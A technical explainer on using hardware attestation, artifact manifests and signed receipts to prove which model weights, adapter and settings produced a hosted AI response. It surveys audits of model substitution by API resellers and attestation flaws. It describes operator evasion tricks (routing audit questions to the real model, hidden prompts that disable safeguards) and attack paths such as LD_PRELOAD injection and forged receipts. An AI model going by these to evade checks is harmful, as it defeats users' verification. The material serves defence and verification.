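# How to prove which model weights, adapter and configuration produced an AI response

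## What a user wants proved about a response, and what attestation provides

Most users of large language models use them as hosted services. Their program sends a prompt and a model name to an application programming interface (API) on somebody else's computers, and gets back text, a token count and usually the same model name. The program cannot tell from this exchange whether the named model produced the text. Attestation, a technique from computer security, can supply part of the missing proof. A processor signs a statement about the software it is running, and a remote party checks the signature before trusting the machine. With some further steps, an operator can use the same technique to give every response a signed record of the files and settings that produced it.

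Users can seldom avoid relying on an operator by running the model themselves. *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) cites the developer's guide to Kimi K2, a model whose weights anyone may download. According to the guide, the smallest deployment with 8-bit weights and a long context needs 16 data-centre GPUs. Users therefore rent access, and the model field in the reply contains whatever the operator's software writes there. Wu and colleagues class such model names as claims, not attestations.

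### What a model name leaves open

How a named model behaves depends on several files and settings, together called the model artifacts. Base weights are the billions of numbers that training produced, and a checkpoint is one saved set of them. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that the server applies on top of the base weights to change the model's behaviour. Most adapters use low-rank adaptation (LoRA). For a weight matrix W in the base model, a LoRA adapter holds two thin matrices, B and A, and the server computes with W + BA. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and the rank is 16, B and A together hold 131,072 numbers, under 1% of the 16.8 million in W. Because adapters are so small, a server can keep one base model and many adapters in memory and choose an adapter for each request.

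A tokenizer splits text into the units that the model processes, and a prompt template arranges instructions and messages into one sequence. The numeric format is the precision in which the server stores and multiplies the weights. Quantization reduces that precision to 8 or 4 bits per number, which saves memory and slightly changes the outputs. The serving configuration covers the remaining settings, including the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model), the sampling temperature, the limit on context length and the budget for reasoning before an answer.

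A model's name determines very little about the weights, adapter and configuration behind a response. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, found that 23 of the 29 providers they observed in late 2025 offered DeepSeek-V3/R1. They distinguish between claiming that a service runs some model in a family, a particular named variant, or one exact checkpoint. A claim about the checkpoint needs evidence about the released weights, and Li and colleagues decline to make that claim for every provider in their data.

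The simplest way for a provider to misrepresent a model is to run a smaller one under its name. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) give the example of running the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 in place of the 405-billion-parameter version. They also list substituting a more heavily quantized copy, a model from another family, or a fine-tuned variant of the right model, a category that includes using the wrong adapter. A provider might also substitute a model without intending fraud, for example by sending overflow requests under heavy load to a copy fine-tuned on different data.

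The instructions can also be wrong even when the weights are right. A relay, meaning a reseller that passes requests on to other companies' models, can override the system prompt and decoding settings or add a hidden prompt. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, point out that a hidden prompt may even disable the model's safeguards.

An operator may also move a request to another model for its own reasons, which is called fallback. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, quotes the company as saying that it was rerouting users away from GPT-5.3-Codex if their traffic had tripped its cybersecurity checks, and that notices in its coding tools were still only planned. An API client in the same position gets an error code, so the intervention is visible. Sometimes the operator announces the change. The AI Downside's *DeepSeek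 Is Retiring V4 Pro and Routing You to Flash* (2026) reports that DeepSeek plans to send every request for `deepseek-v4-pro` to the smaller V4.1 Flash from 14 September 2026, at Flash's lower price. Such an announced change isn't deceptive, but a program whose author missed the news would keep requesting V4 Pro and receive responses from V4.1 Flash.

### How often the name is wrong

The most detailed evidence comes from *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), an audit of "shadow APIs". These third-party services sell access to proprietary models through the reseller's own credentials, bypass the developers' regional restrictions, and do not document where requests go. The team started with papers accepted at the 2024 ICLR (machine learning) and ACL (language) conferences. Of the 2,113 papers with public code, 92 had projects that called a language-model API, and 21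 of those called a shadow API. The team then searched GitHub for the shadow APIs' addresses, collected new addresses from the results, and repeated the search until it found no more. It identified 17 services and 187 research papers that used them, 116 of which had already been accepted at peer-reviewed venues. Individuals without a transparent identity ran 15 of the 17 services.

The team chose three services for closer testing, based on popularity, accessibility and range of models, and examined eight models on each, or 24 endpoints in total. It mainly used LLMmap, a fingerprinting tool that sends chosen questions and compares the answers with those of known models. Eleven of the 24 endpoints (46%) matched a model other than the one advertised, and three more matched the advertised model but at a suspiciously large distance. GPT-5 on two of the services looked like GLM-4-9B, an open model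 with 9 billion parameters, and GPT-4o-mini on one service looked like the even smaller Qwen2.5-7B.

On test endpoints where the team knew the true model, LLMmap raised a false alarm 3% of the time. At that rate one would expect less than one false alarm in 24, so chance is a poor explanation for eleven. But four of the eleven matched a larger or newer sibling of the advertised model, such as GPT-4o for GPT-4o-mini. A provider trying to save money would have little reason to make that substitution, and these matches may partly reflect LLMmap's difficulty telling siblings apart. However, one of the services did charge about seven times the official rate for Gemini 2.0 Flash while its answers matched Gemini 2.5 Flash. Zhang and colleagues treat a match as evidence of substitution, not proof, and they do not extend the result to the other 14 services.

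Gemini 2.5 Flash matched its own fingerprint on all three services, but its accuracy on MedQA, a set of questions from the US medical licensing exam, fell from 83.82% on Google's own API to about 37%. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that the resellers served the real model with its reasoning budget cut or switched off. If they are right, the weights were as advertised, and a record that covered only the weights would have missed the setting that lowered accuracy by about 47 percentage points.

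Commercial gateways, which sell access to many developers' models through a single account, vary widely in how closely their replies match those of the official APIs. Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, trained classifiers on replies from the official APIs and ran them on ten gateways, with 275 replies per model. For GPT-5, the classifier recognised 97% of the official replies. Of the nine gateways that offered the model, three scored within three percentage points of that, one scored 35% and another 13%. The researchers also ran a 25-turn conversation in which the user states a preference early on and later changes it. The official GPT-4o passed the check at turn 24 in all five runs, while one gateway passed it in only one run. That gateway may have used a weaker model or silently dropped the older part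 of the conversation.

Hosts of open-weight models also differ, often with no sign of bad faith. In the summer of 2024, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compared 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models with Meta's reference weights and found that 11 had a different output distribution. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, requested one open-weight model from several providers and could distinguish 14 of 15 pairs of providers. They attribute the differences to quantization and low-level GPU routines. They also study "dilution", where a gateway swaps the model on only a fraction of requests. This is the worst case for the user, because an endpoint can do well in an audit and still use the wrong model for the one response that mattered.

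All of this evidence comes from outside the server, which limits what it can prove. Miao and colleagues state that their test judges how an endpoint behaves and does not verify its weights, so a changed setting can trigger it even when the right model is running. Tests can also miss a substitution. Cai and colleagues trained text classifiers to distinguish four models from their 8-bit versions, and accuracy stayed between 48% and 52%, about the same as guessing. An operator who recognises the test questions can send those to the real model and everything else to a cheaper one, and Wu and colleagues observe that a lookup table is enough to do this for any fixed public set of questions. Statistical tests can make substitution riskier for the operator. Cryptographic proofs of the computation may one day do better, but for large models they still take a lot of computation. Direct evidence about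 one response requires a record of what happened inside the server, made in a way the operator cannot fake.

### What the hardware signs

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor that isolates running code and data from the machine's owner and can prove what software it loaded. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic on the design of private inference services, describes an environment where even the operating system's kernel cannot read the protected memory, debugging features do not work, and the hardware can produce a signed document that identifies the running code. Most of the interest in TEEs is about privacy, but isolation also matters for provenance because an owner who could write to the memory could change the weights just after they were checked.

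The form of TEE that suits a language model is the confidential VM, which protects a virtual machine's entire memory. Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP are the common versions. GPU confidential mode extends this protection to the GPU, where most of the model's computation runs. In *OpenPcc* (2026), an open-source serving system for Intel TDX and Nvidia's H100, for example, the confidential VM starts with the GPU attached, then the processor and GPU set up a secure session and encrypt the data they exchange. The GPU also proves its identity and the state of its firmware.

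The proof itself begins with a hash, a short string computed from a file in such a way that nobody knows how to make two different files give the same string. A measurement is a hash of loaded software that the hardware records. A typical machine measures each component before running it and folds the result into a register:

new register value = hash(old register value ‖ hash of the component)

where ‖ means "followed by". Software can add to such a register but cannot set it to a value of its choice, so the final value depends on everything measured and on the order.

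On request, the hardware signs the measurements with a key that can be traced to the chip's manufacturer, producing a signed statement called a quote. The quote includes a short field, the report data (64 bytes on TDX and SEV-SNP), which the attested software fills with data for the signature to cover. Common choices are the hash of a public key, which ties the key to this machine and this software, and a nonce, a random value that the checking party has just chosen. A quote that contains the nonce cannot be older than the nonce, so the operator cannot replay an earlier one.

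To check a quote, a client has to follow a chain of certificates, look up firmware versions, and compare the reported hashes with known-good ones, called reference values. The client can leave this to a verification service, which returns a signed verdict on the quote with an expiry time, called an attestation token.

In the usual terms of remote attestation, the attester is the machine that produces the evidence, the verifier appraises it, and the relying party, here the client, acts on the verdict. A client may also be its own verifier. An operator should not be the only verifier of its own machines, and *OpenPcc* raises this objection to Apple's Private Cloud Compute, where Apple both runs the service and vouches for the hardware. With commodity chips, Intel, AMD or Nvidia provides the root of trust. The user then relies on the hardware manufacturer's integrity instead of the provider's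 honesty, as Cai and colleagues point out.

### From a machine to a response

Suppose a client checks a server's quote and finds that the measurements of the firmware, kernel and inference program all match their reference values. The weights are data that the program reads from disk after it starts, so the quote would look the same with any weights unless someone had arranged for the evidence to include their hash. If the operator loads a different adapter after the check and then the server sends a response, the quote is still genuine and its measurements are still correct, but the client can't tell from it which adapter was used.

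A new quote with a new nonce would narrow the gap in time without closing it, because a quote describes a machine and the user is asking about a piece of text. An encrypted channel helps more. In *OpenPcc*, the server's public key is part of the attestation token and the client encrypts its request to that key, so only the attested machine can read the request. This gives the client good reason to believe that the same machine produced the answer, but little evidence to show anyone else. Both ends hold the session key, so the client could have made up the encrypted answer itself, and an auditor who sees the transcript later has to trust the client.

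*AEX* (Guan, 2026) proposes adding a signed object to each API reply that ties the client's request to the output it received. The client can then detect a middleman who alters either one. Guan states that the signature does not prove which weights ran or that no hidden prompt was present, and if the signer is dishonest, it proves only that they signed the object.

The user wants evidence that a particular set of weights, adapter and configuration produced this response to this request. That takes a chain of five links.

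1. From the artifacts to a manifest digest. The server hashes every model artifact and lists the hashes in an artifact manifest, and the hash of that list is the manifest digest. Without this link the record contains only a name, which fits many different sets of files.
2. From the digest to the attested server. Measured software computes the digest from the files that it really loads, and puts it where the hardware's signature covers it. Without this link the operator can publish the digest of the good model and run another.
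3. From the server to the receipt key. The software generates a signing key inside the TEE and commits to it in the report data. Without this link a signature could come from any computer, including an ordinary one that runs a cheaper model.
4. From the key to the receipt. For each response the key signs a receipt, a short record with the manifest digest and a pointer to the attestation evidence. Without this link the client knows what the machine was able to run and has to guess what it ran this time.
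5. From the receipt to the bytes the client holds. The receipt includes hashes of the request and the response, and the client computes both again from its own copies. Without this link anyone can staple a genuine receipt to a different text.

A client can only use the chain if it knows the expected hashes. Cai and colleagues list this among the obstacles to TEEs, since the serving software has to be open to inspection and someone has to publish hashes for it and for the weights. If a developer keeps its weights secret, outsiders cannot compute their expected hash. They can still see whether two responses carry the same hash, or whether the hash has changed over time.

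The chain also needs the operator's cooperation, and a reseller that passes off a 9-billion-parameter model as GPT-5 will not offer receipts. An honest relay can forward the receipt from the company that ran the model. If the relay adds a hidden prompt to the request or edits the answer, the hashes in the receipt no longer match the client's copies of the request and answer, and the check fails.

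## Identifying the weights, adapter and configuration by hash

A manifest digest covers only the artifacts that the manifest lists. If the operator omits a file or setting that affects responses, two deployments can differ in it and still have the same digest. A client can therefore conclude from equal digests that two deployments behave alike only if the manifest lists every such file and setting. Behaving alike here means that, for the same request, both deployments would produce each possible text with practically the same probability.

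*PAL\*M* (2026), which describes a system for attesting operations on language models in a confidential VM, defines the evidence for a single inference as hashes of the query, model, tokenizer and response, plus a report on the GPU. The definition omits the prompt template and the default sampling settings, so an operator could double the default temperature without changing the model or tokenizer hash.

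### What the manifest has to list

Publishers usually split the weights of a large model into several files, or shards, and each shard needs a hash. The configuration file also needs one because it sets the number of layers and how the model encodes each token's position. A server that reads a different value for either computes a different result from the same weights. A quantized copy of the weights consists of different bytes, so it needs its own hashes. Sharif's proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets internet standards, covers signatures over both full-precision and quantized weights.

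An adapter consists of its matrices B and A and a short configuration file, and the manifest needs both. The server computes W + sBA, where W is the base matrix and s is a scaling factor. Usually s = α/r, where r is the rank and α is a number the adapter's developer picked. A common variant, rank-stabilized LoRA, uses s = α/√r. With r = 64 and α = 64, the usual formula gives s = 1 and the variant gives s = 8. Changing one value in the configuration file can therefore make the adapter's contribution eight times as large without changing the hash of the file that contains the matrices.

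The tokenizer, the prompt template and any hidden system prompt determine what the model reads. Some templates and system prompts insert the current date. For these, the manifest should contain the hash of the text with the date placeholder still in it, or the hash will change every day.

The remaining entries in the manifest describe the server. A flag can make the server convert 16-bit weights to 8 bits as it loads them, which makes the model in memory less precise without changing the hashes of the files on disk. Other flags limit the context length or the reasoning budget. Some servers use speculative decoding, in which a small draft model proposes tokens and the large model accepts or rejects them. The manifest should then identify the draft model too, because some acceptance rules change the output. It should identify the server program by both hash and version number, and record the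 value of every flag, including those left at their defaults, because defaults change between versions. It should also record the default sampling settings, which apply when a request doesn't specify its own.

### Settings that change from request to request

A digest that the server computes at load cannot cover a value that changes with each request. This causes little trouble when the client chooses the value, such as a temperature of 0.2, because the client sends it in the request and the receipt will include a hash of the request. The manifest needs to hold only the default and any rule the server uses to alter what the client sent, such as a cap on answer length.

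Values that the operator chooses for each request are harder to prove, since the client never sees them. An operator may use a different hidden system prompt for each customer, or cut the reasoning budget when its machines are busy. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, built a system that runs language models in a TEE on several parties' private data. It hashes the weights once and includes the system prompt in the evidence for every inference. An operator with only a few prompts could instead write a separate manifest for each.

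*Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026), an IETF draft that defines a receipt format, mentions sampling settings and a separate hash of the system prompt only as candidates for a later version. Recording the sampling settings would let a client reject a response whose recorded temperature differs from the expected one. Tsyrulnikov warns that the client could not confirm the temperature by rerunning the request, because inference on production hardware does not reproduce its output bit for bit. The client would have to rely on the attested software to record the settings it actually used.

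The adapter can also change with each request when many customers share one base model. The simplest solution is to write a manifest in advance for each combination of base model and adapter. The receipt then includes the digest of the combination that served the request.

### One base model with two adapters

In this example, an operator serves a base model with two adapters, A, trained on customer-support conversations, and B, trained on legal documents. The base model has 8 billion parameters in bf16, which uses 2 bytes per number, so its weights occupy about 16 GB, in four shards. Both adapters use Duddu and He's settings, rank 64 and α = 64 on every attention and feed-forward matrix. Each adapter has about 2.1% as many parameters as the base model, or 168 million, which occupy 336 MB.

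The manifest for the base model with adapter A could look like this. The hash values are invented and cut to eight characters; real ones have 64.

```
base/weights-1-of-4         4be17a02   5.0 GB
base/weights-2-of-4         91c7d35e   5.0 GB
base/weights-3-of-4         0d5a88f1   4.9 GB
base/weights-4-of-4         e83f2b6c   1.1 GB
base/config                 27b09e14   layers, position encoding
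tokenizer                   b6620fd9
prompt-template             5f3ce7a8
adapter/matrices            a1d94c70   adapter A, 336 MB
adapter/config              38e6b12d   rank 64, alpha 64, s = alpha/r
system-prompt               c90475be   hidden from users
server/program              72fa1de3   exact version
server/flags                16cb83a5   bf16, no runtime quantization,

context limit 32,768 tokens
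server/sampling-defaults    d4570e9b   temperature 0.7, top-p 0.9

manifest digest D_A         7c19e5b3
```

For adapter B, the operator changes one entry:

```
adapter/matrices            f80b36d2   adapter B, 336 MB

manifest digest D_B         2ea6904f
```

D_A and D_B look unrelated because a change anywhere in the input gives each of the digest's 256 bits an even chance of flipping. Someone with only the two digests can tell that the deployments differ, but not how. The two manifests show that 12 of the 13 entries agree and that the difference is in the adapter's matrices. An operator therefore helps its clients by giving them the whole manifest, which doesn't reveal the contents of any file.

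Both sides have to write the manifest identically, since adding a space or swapping two lines would change the digest. The format must fix the order of the entries and the spelling of every value.

Different digests are weak evidence that two deployments behave differently. The operator might split the same weights into eight shards, or merge the LoRA update sBA into the base weights and save the result as a new model. Either step changes the digest but leaves the answers the same or nearly the same.

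### Ways of computing the hash

Tsyrulnikov's draft defines three ways to compute a model hash. The simplest applies SHA-256, a standard hash function, to a single weights file. If the weights come in shards, the server can join them in alphabetical order by name and hash the result. Both methods detect a change to any bit of the weights but not a replaced tokenizer or template.

The draft's remaining option is to hash a manifest of per-file hashes, as in the example. OpenSSF, an industry foundation for open-source security, uses this structure in its format for signing models, where one signature covers a list of all the files in a release. The *model-signing* software, as documented in *model-signing 1.1.1*, stores the list as pairs of file path and digest, and recomputes the digests when a user verifies a download. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* argues that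 the older practices of signing a whole package or signing each file separately suit models badly. With separate signatures, for example, an attacker can combine genuine weights from one release with a genuine tokenizer from another, and every signature will still verify.

A list of per-file hashes also means that only the adapter's files need hashing when a new adapter is added, because the base model's hashes remain valid. Duddu and He instead compute one digest over the base weights and the adapter together. This identifies the combination just as well, but comparing two such digests cannot show that the combinations have the same base.

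The client has to know which method the server used, since each method gives a different hash for the same files. Tsyrulnikov's format has an optional field for naming the method. If the field is missing, the client can still compare the hash with one it knows to be good, but it doesn't know how to recompute the hash from the files.

If the software hashes a whole file before the server loads it, the file can change between the two steps. The untrusted host controls a confidential VM's disk, so it could supply the right bytes when the software hashes the file and different bytes when the server loads it. The software must therefore copy the file into protected memory, then hash and load that copy. *PAL\*M*, for example, measures inputs only once they are in the VM's own memory.

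Another way to close the gap is to check every piece of the file as the server reads it. Tinfoil, a company that serves models from TEEs, explains its method in *How Tinfoil Proves Exactly What Model Is Running* (2026). Its tool Modelwrap packs the model's files into a read-only disk image and divides the image into 4 KB blocks. It then builds a Merkle tree by hashing every block, hashing those hashes in groups of 128, and repeating the grouping until a single root hash remains. When the server reads a block, a Linux kernel feature called dm-verity hashes that block and follows the tree up to the root. If the result doesn't match, the read fails and the server never receives the block. The server program needs no changes.

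For the 16 GB base model, the tree has about 3.9 million blocks at the bottom and four levels of hashes above them. Each 4,096-byte block adds a 32-byte hash, which is 1/128 of its size. All four levels of hashes together take up about 126 MB. This 0.8% overhead agrees with Tinfoil's measurements.

Software that hashes files at load accepts any adapter and records its hash, so a wrong one shows up later as an unexpected digest. But a dm-verity volume supplies only data that the operator committed to beforehand, which suits base weights because they seldom change. It is awkward for adapters that arrive during the day, since the operator would have to build and attach a volume for each. A server can use both methods, listing the volume's root hash in the manifest for the base model and ordinary file hashes for the adapters.

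### What hashing costs, and why the server does it at load

The experiments in *PAL\*M* supply a measured rate. On a machine with Intel TDX and an H100 GPU, the hashing for one inference with Llama 3.1 8B took 27.2 seconds. The model's files came to 15 GB and the other inputs were tiny, so the rate was about 0.55 GB per second. Two models of half that size gave 0.49. Applying the higher figure to the example gives:

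- base weights: 16 GB ÷ 0.55 GB/s ≈ 29 seconds
- one adapter: 0.336 GB ÷ 0.55 GB/s ≈ 0.6 seconds
- the manifest itself, a little over 1 KB: 2 to 3 microseconds

Duddu and He report a longer time, 58 to 65 seconds, for models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on the same type of machine. Their figure apparently includes a second 8-billion-parameter model that checks the outputs for leaks, which would roughly double the number of bytes and leave the rate about the same.

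Hashing the shards on separate processor cores is faster. SHA-256 can use only one core per file, because each step depends on the result of the previous one. The largest shard in the example is 5 GB, so four cores would finish in about 9 seconds if the disk could read the data fast enough.

A Merkle tree allows far more parallel work, because the computer can hash all the blocks independently. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) moved this work to the GPU. Hashing GPT2-XL, a model with 1.6 billion parameters, had taken up to 26 seconds on a CPU, depending on the hash function. Sentry's fastest GPU design was 11 to 269 times as fast as the CPU, depending on the model and the hash function. For SHA-256 it was at most 30 times as fast, because modern CPUs have special instructions for that function. Sentry can also hash each layer separately, which would show an auditor which layers fine-tuning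 had changed, though this version is usually slower.

dm-verity checks the weights as they load. Tinfoil found that the first read of a model from a fast disk took about 80% longer with verification. If the disk alone needed 4 seconds to read the 16 GB, loading would take about 7 with verification. The operator also has to build the image once per release, which took Tinfoil 4 minutes and 5 seconds for a 183 GB model. At that speed, the 16 GB example would take about 21 seconds. Once the weights are in GPU memory, dm-verity has nothing left to check, so inference runs at full speed.

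Hashing the model again for every request would make responses too slow. In *PAL\*M*, answering one prompt took 43.3 seconds with full evidence and 14.5 seconds without it. A session of 50 prompts that hashed the model only once took 256 seconds, compared with 227 seconds without evidence. Hashing again before each prompt would have added about 1,360 seconds to the 227-second baseline. Even if a GPU cut the 29-second overhead to one second, users would notice the delay before every answer.

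Repeating the hash would also gain very little. As long as the weights stay in protected memory, the machine's owner cannot alter them, so a second hash would give the same result as the first. The server can store the digest at load and copy it into each receipt. It has to hash again only when it loads something new, and a new adapter takes 0.6 seconds because the base model's hashes are still valid.

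### The limits of a model hash

A hash identifies stored files, but the GPU's computation can differ from what those files specify. Tsyrulnikov gives runtime quantization, kernel fusion and speculative decoding as examples. Kernel fusion merges several GPU operations into one, which can change how the results round. A manifest that includes the server's program and flags narrows this gap, because they determine which optimizations the server applies. Even so, the same deployment can round differently on another type of GPU or when it handles more requests at once, and a small rounding difference sometimes changes which token is chosen. A client should therefore expect two deployments with equal digests to give similar distributions of answers, but not identical texts.

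Hashing the weights in GPU memory, as Sentry does, would detect a conversion made during loading. But servers arrange and merge weights in memory differently, so a publisher would have to supply a separate known-good hash for every server version and format, instead of the one hash per file that is enough today.

A digest is also no evidence of quality. Imamura (2026), in *Attestable Audit*, traces this point to Sadeghi and Stüble, who argued in 2004 that a program's digest identifies it but guarantees nothing about its behaviour. If a model has a hidden backdoor, a client who checks its hash can confirm that the server is running that model, but the check won't reveal the backdoor.

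### Who gives the digest a name

D_A doesn't identify a model until someone publishes a reference value that ties it to a specific release of that model. For open weights, the natural source of this value is the developer or the site that distributes the files. NVIDIA, for example, uses the OpenSSF format to sign every version of the models it hosts in its NGC catalogue. A client can then compare the base entries in an operator's manifest with hashes that the operator did not supply.

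Anyone can compute the reference value for open weights if they start from the same files. The files under a model's name on Hugging Face, the main site for open models, may change, so Tinfoil starts from one exact commit, a fixed snapshot of the files. Its open-source tool *modelwrap* (2026) builds the disk image reproducibly, so a client who repeats the build should get the same root hash.

No single party can vouch for the whole manifest. The reference value for an adapter must come from whoever trained it, often the customer, and only the operator knows the intended system prompt and flags. A client who accepts the operator's reference values needs some assurance that the operator won't quietly change them. Tinfoil lists the hashes of its firmware, VM image and weights in a public file and records the measurements of each release in a public append-only log.

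Even when the weights are secret, the digest can still show that the model has not changed. If a client stores D_A in January and finds it again in a receipt in June, every file and setting on the list is the same as before, as long as the software that computes the digest can be trusted. Imamura describes a suitable arrangement, in which the inference server is open source and attested and only the weights are secret. The client can trust the digest because it can inspect the program that produced it.

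Publishing the digest does not reveal the weights, because no one will guess 16 GB of data. As Imamura notes, a digest hides only data that is too unpredictable to guess. A user can discover a short system prompt by hashing thousands of likely prompts until one matches. The operator can prevent this by adding a salt, a string of random bytes, to the prompt before hashing it. The operator has to keep the salt secret and reuse it, because a new salt would change the digest and make the same prompt look like a new one.

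If a model's weights are secret, clients have to trust the developer about which model a digest belongs to. When a developer publishes a digest for its best model, clients can check that they are all getting the same model, and that it is the one independent testers used. But the developer could have published the digest of a smaller model under that name from the start.

An auditor can link the digest to test results, which are firmer evidence about a model than its name. A later post by Tinfoil (2026) describes a "clean room" in which a laboratory's weights and an auditor's test run together inside a TEE. The auditor receives the results without seeing the weights, and both sides get proof of what ran. Imamura proposes that the TEE sign the test results together with the digest of the tested artifact. A client who later finds that digest in a receipt would know that the results apply to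 the model that answered. This is still mostly a design, since Imamura's prototype audits Python scripts, not weights. A developer could also run many audits and publish only the flattering ones, so Imamura advises clients to specify the audits they require rather than accept whichever results the developer offers.

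## Linking the hash and the signing key to the attested machine

A manifest digest such as D_A, the digest for the base model with adapter A, is evidence of what a machine is running only if the hardware signs a value that depends on the weights. The operator can make the weights part of the software image that the hardware measures, or the measured software can hash whatever weights it loads and report the result.

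### Weights in the measured image

When a confidential VM launches, the hardware measures a small amount of data that determines the rest of what the VM loads, because the 16 GB of weights are not yet in memory. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) describes how a service that runs language models on users' messages does this. AMD's hardware measures the firmware, the kernel, the kernel's command line and a small startup filesystem. The startup filesystem contains the hash of the main filesystem, and the main filesystem contains a manifest with the expected hashes of further packages.

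An operator can add weights to such a chain by storing them on a dm-verity volume and writing the volume's root hash, which changes if any block of the weights changes, into the kernel's command line. The client then has only one measurement to compare. But switching from adapter A to adapter B changes that measurement, so the operator has to restart the VM and clients need a new reference value.

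Confidential Containers, an open-source system for running packaged applications in confidential VMs, keeps the same image when the application changes. According to Imamura, the host writes the hash of a policy into a configuration field of the quote at launch. The policy lists the hashes of permitted containers, and measured software inside the VM enforces it. An operator could list the hashes of permitted weights in the same way.

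### Trusting a digest because of the code that computed it

An operator that changes adapters often will prefer to measure only the server software and let it report the digest of the weights. The hardware then never checks the weights, so the client needs some other reason to believe the digest. Imamura gives one for an open-source server with secret weights. Applied to D_A, the argument has four steps:

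1. The hardware signs a measurement of the server software.
2. The client builds the software from its published source and gets the same measurement, so it knows which code the machine is running.
3. The client reads the code and finds that the server hashes all the files it loads, and that nothing else can set the digest.
4. The server reports D_A. Since this code can report only the hash of what it loaded, the machine must have loaded the files behind D_A.

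Step 2 is hard because two builds of the same source often differ slightly unless the developer has worked to make them identical. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), a review of Meta's service by the security firm Trail of Bits, reports that full reproducibility remained a challenge. Step 3 requires someone to judge the code, and most clients will have to rely on an outside expert for that.

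The argument applies twice in Meta's service. A user's phone connects to one confidential VM, the orchestrator, which passes work to other VMs that run the models. The orchestrator checks the evidence from a model's VM before connecting to it. Measured software in each VM checks the artifacts it loads against entries in an append-only log run by Cloudflare. Meta keeps its models and system prompts private but promises to release the binaries to eligible researchers. The phone therefore relies on the orchestrator's code to check the model's VM, and on that VM's code to check the weights.

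The server can put the digest in the quote's report data or in a register that software can only extend. It can also sign the digest in each receipt with a key that the quote covers. Tsyrulnikov's receipt format signs the digest this way, which suits a server with many adapters because the digest can change between receipts while the quote stays the same. Tsyrulnikov warns that a model hash in a receipt does not by itself prove that the machine loaded the model. The client still has to verify the server software and how it loads models.

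On TDX, the client also has to check that the evidence covers the right software. Tsyrulnikov's format requires the registers that describe the platform but lets a receipt omit those that hold the application's measurement. If the client accepts a receipt without the application registers, it can verify that the platform is genuine but not which server program computed the digest.

### Closed code and flawed code

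If the operator publishes only a binary, the client can still compute its measurement and try to analyse it. If the operator publishes neither source nor binary, steps 2 and 3 fail. The client then learns only that some program with a certain measurement is running, and that program could report D_A regardless of what it has loaded.

Imamura proposes a way to check secret source code without revealing it, using two public programs that run in TEEs. The builder compiles the source and obtains a quote that covers the source hash and the measurement of the compiled program. The auditor runs automated checks on the same source and obtains a quote that covers the source hash and the results. The client confirms that both quotes contain the same source hash and build settings, and that the running server's measurement matches the one in the builder's quote. These checks show that the server was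 built from the source code that produced those audit results.

How much this helps depends on the audit. A formal proof that the server hashes every file it loads could replace most of step 3. A fuzzing run, which feeds a program large numbers of unusual inputs, shows only that no failure turned up during that run. A malicious compiler could also insert a backdoor when compiling harmless source code, so the builder and auditor have to be open to inspection. Imamura's prototype, which audits Python scripts, runs only a syntax check and a security scanner.

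Open code can also have flaws that defeat the argument. Trail of Bits found 28 issues in Meta's service before launch, eight of them severe. In one case, the VM read a file of environment variables after the hardware had taken the measurement. An insider could have set LD_PRELOAD in that file, which makes Linux load an extra library into a program as it starts. The attestation would still have been valid while the library copied users' messages to another server. Such a library could also replace the server's hashing routine with one that always returns the expected value.

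Another flaw let the host supply false ACPI tables, which describe a machine's hardware to the operating system. The host could have listed fake devices able to read and write the VM's memory, and used them to change the weights after the server had hashed them. Meta now restricts the environment variables and checks the tables as the VM starts. Before launch, it fully fixed 16 of the 28 issues and partly fixed four. It chose to leave the other eight, which were minor.

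Policies can also fail. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) lists a critical advisory from August 2026 for Contrast, a confidential-container product from Edgeless Systems. Contrast's generated policies did not detect every substituted container image. A client therefore needs evidence that the code is correct as well as running.

### Tying the receipt key to the quote

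The server also needs a signing key that the client can trace to the attested machine. Tsyrulnikov gives the exact steps for TDX. Inside the TEE, the software generates a key pair for Ed25519, a standard signature scheme, and keeps the private key there. It then hashes the public key together with several other values, puts the hash in the report data, and requests a quote from the hardware.

The hash input has seven fields, in this order. "4 +" means that a 4-byte length comes before the field.

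```
field                                   bytes
label "cyntrisec-tdx-envelope-v2"       4 + 25
platform, e.g. "gcp-cs-tdx"             4 + 10
protocol version                        4
transport public key                    4 + 32
receipt public key                      4 + 32
nonce                                   4 + 32
flag for further platform evidence      1  (1 + 32 if a hash follows)

total                                   156  (188 with the hash)

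report data = SHA-512(all the fields)   64
```

The transport key secures the connection between client and server. The two keys and the nonce alone come to 96 bytes, too long for the 64-byte field, but a SHA-512 hash fits exactly. Without the lengths, someone could move the last character of the label to the start of the platform name and get the same hash from different fields. The label keeps this hash from matching one that another protocol makes from the same values.

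The client verifies the quote, confirms that the nonce is the one it sent, and recomputes the hash from the fields the server supplies. If the hash matches the report data, software with the quoted measurements committed to that receipt key. The client can then use the key to check receipts as long as it accepts the quote.

In AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's isolated virtual machines, the software can put the 32-byte receipt key directly in the `user_data` field of the signed attestation document, so no such hash is needed. The client checks the document's signature against Amazon's root certificate and reads the key from the document. Imamura points out that Nitro relies for its isolation on the hypervisor, the software that manages the virtual machines. The user therefore has to trust Amazon, which runs both the cloud and the hypervisor.

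Each receipt contains the hash of an attestation document, and the client must check that this document covers the key that signed the receipt. Otherwise, an attacker could steal the receipt key from a flawed server, obtain a genuine quote from another machine, and put that quote's hash in a forged receipt. The signature and the quote would both be valid, but the quote would not cover the stolen key. A client that checks the signature and the quote only separately would accept the forgery.

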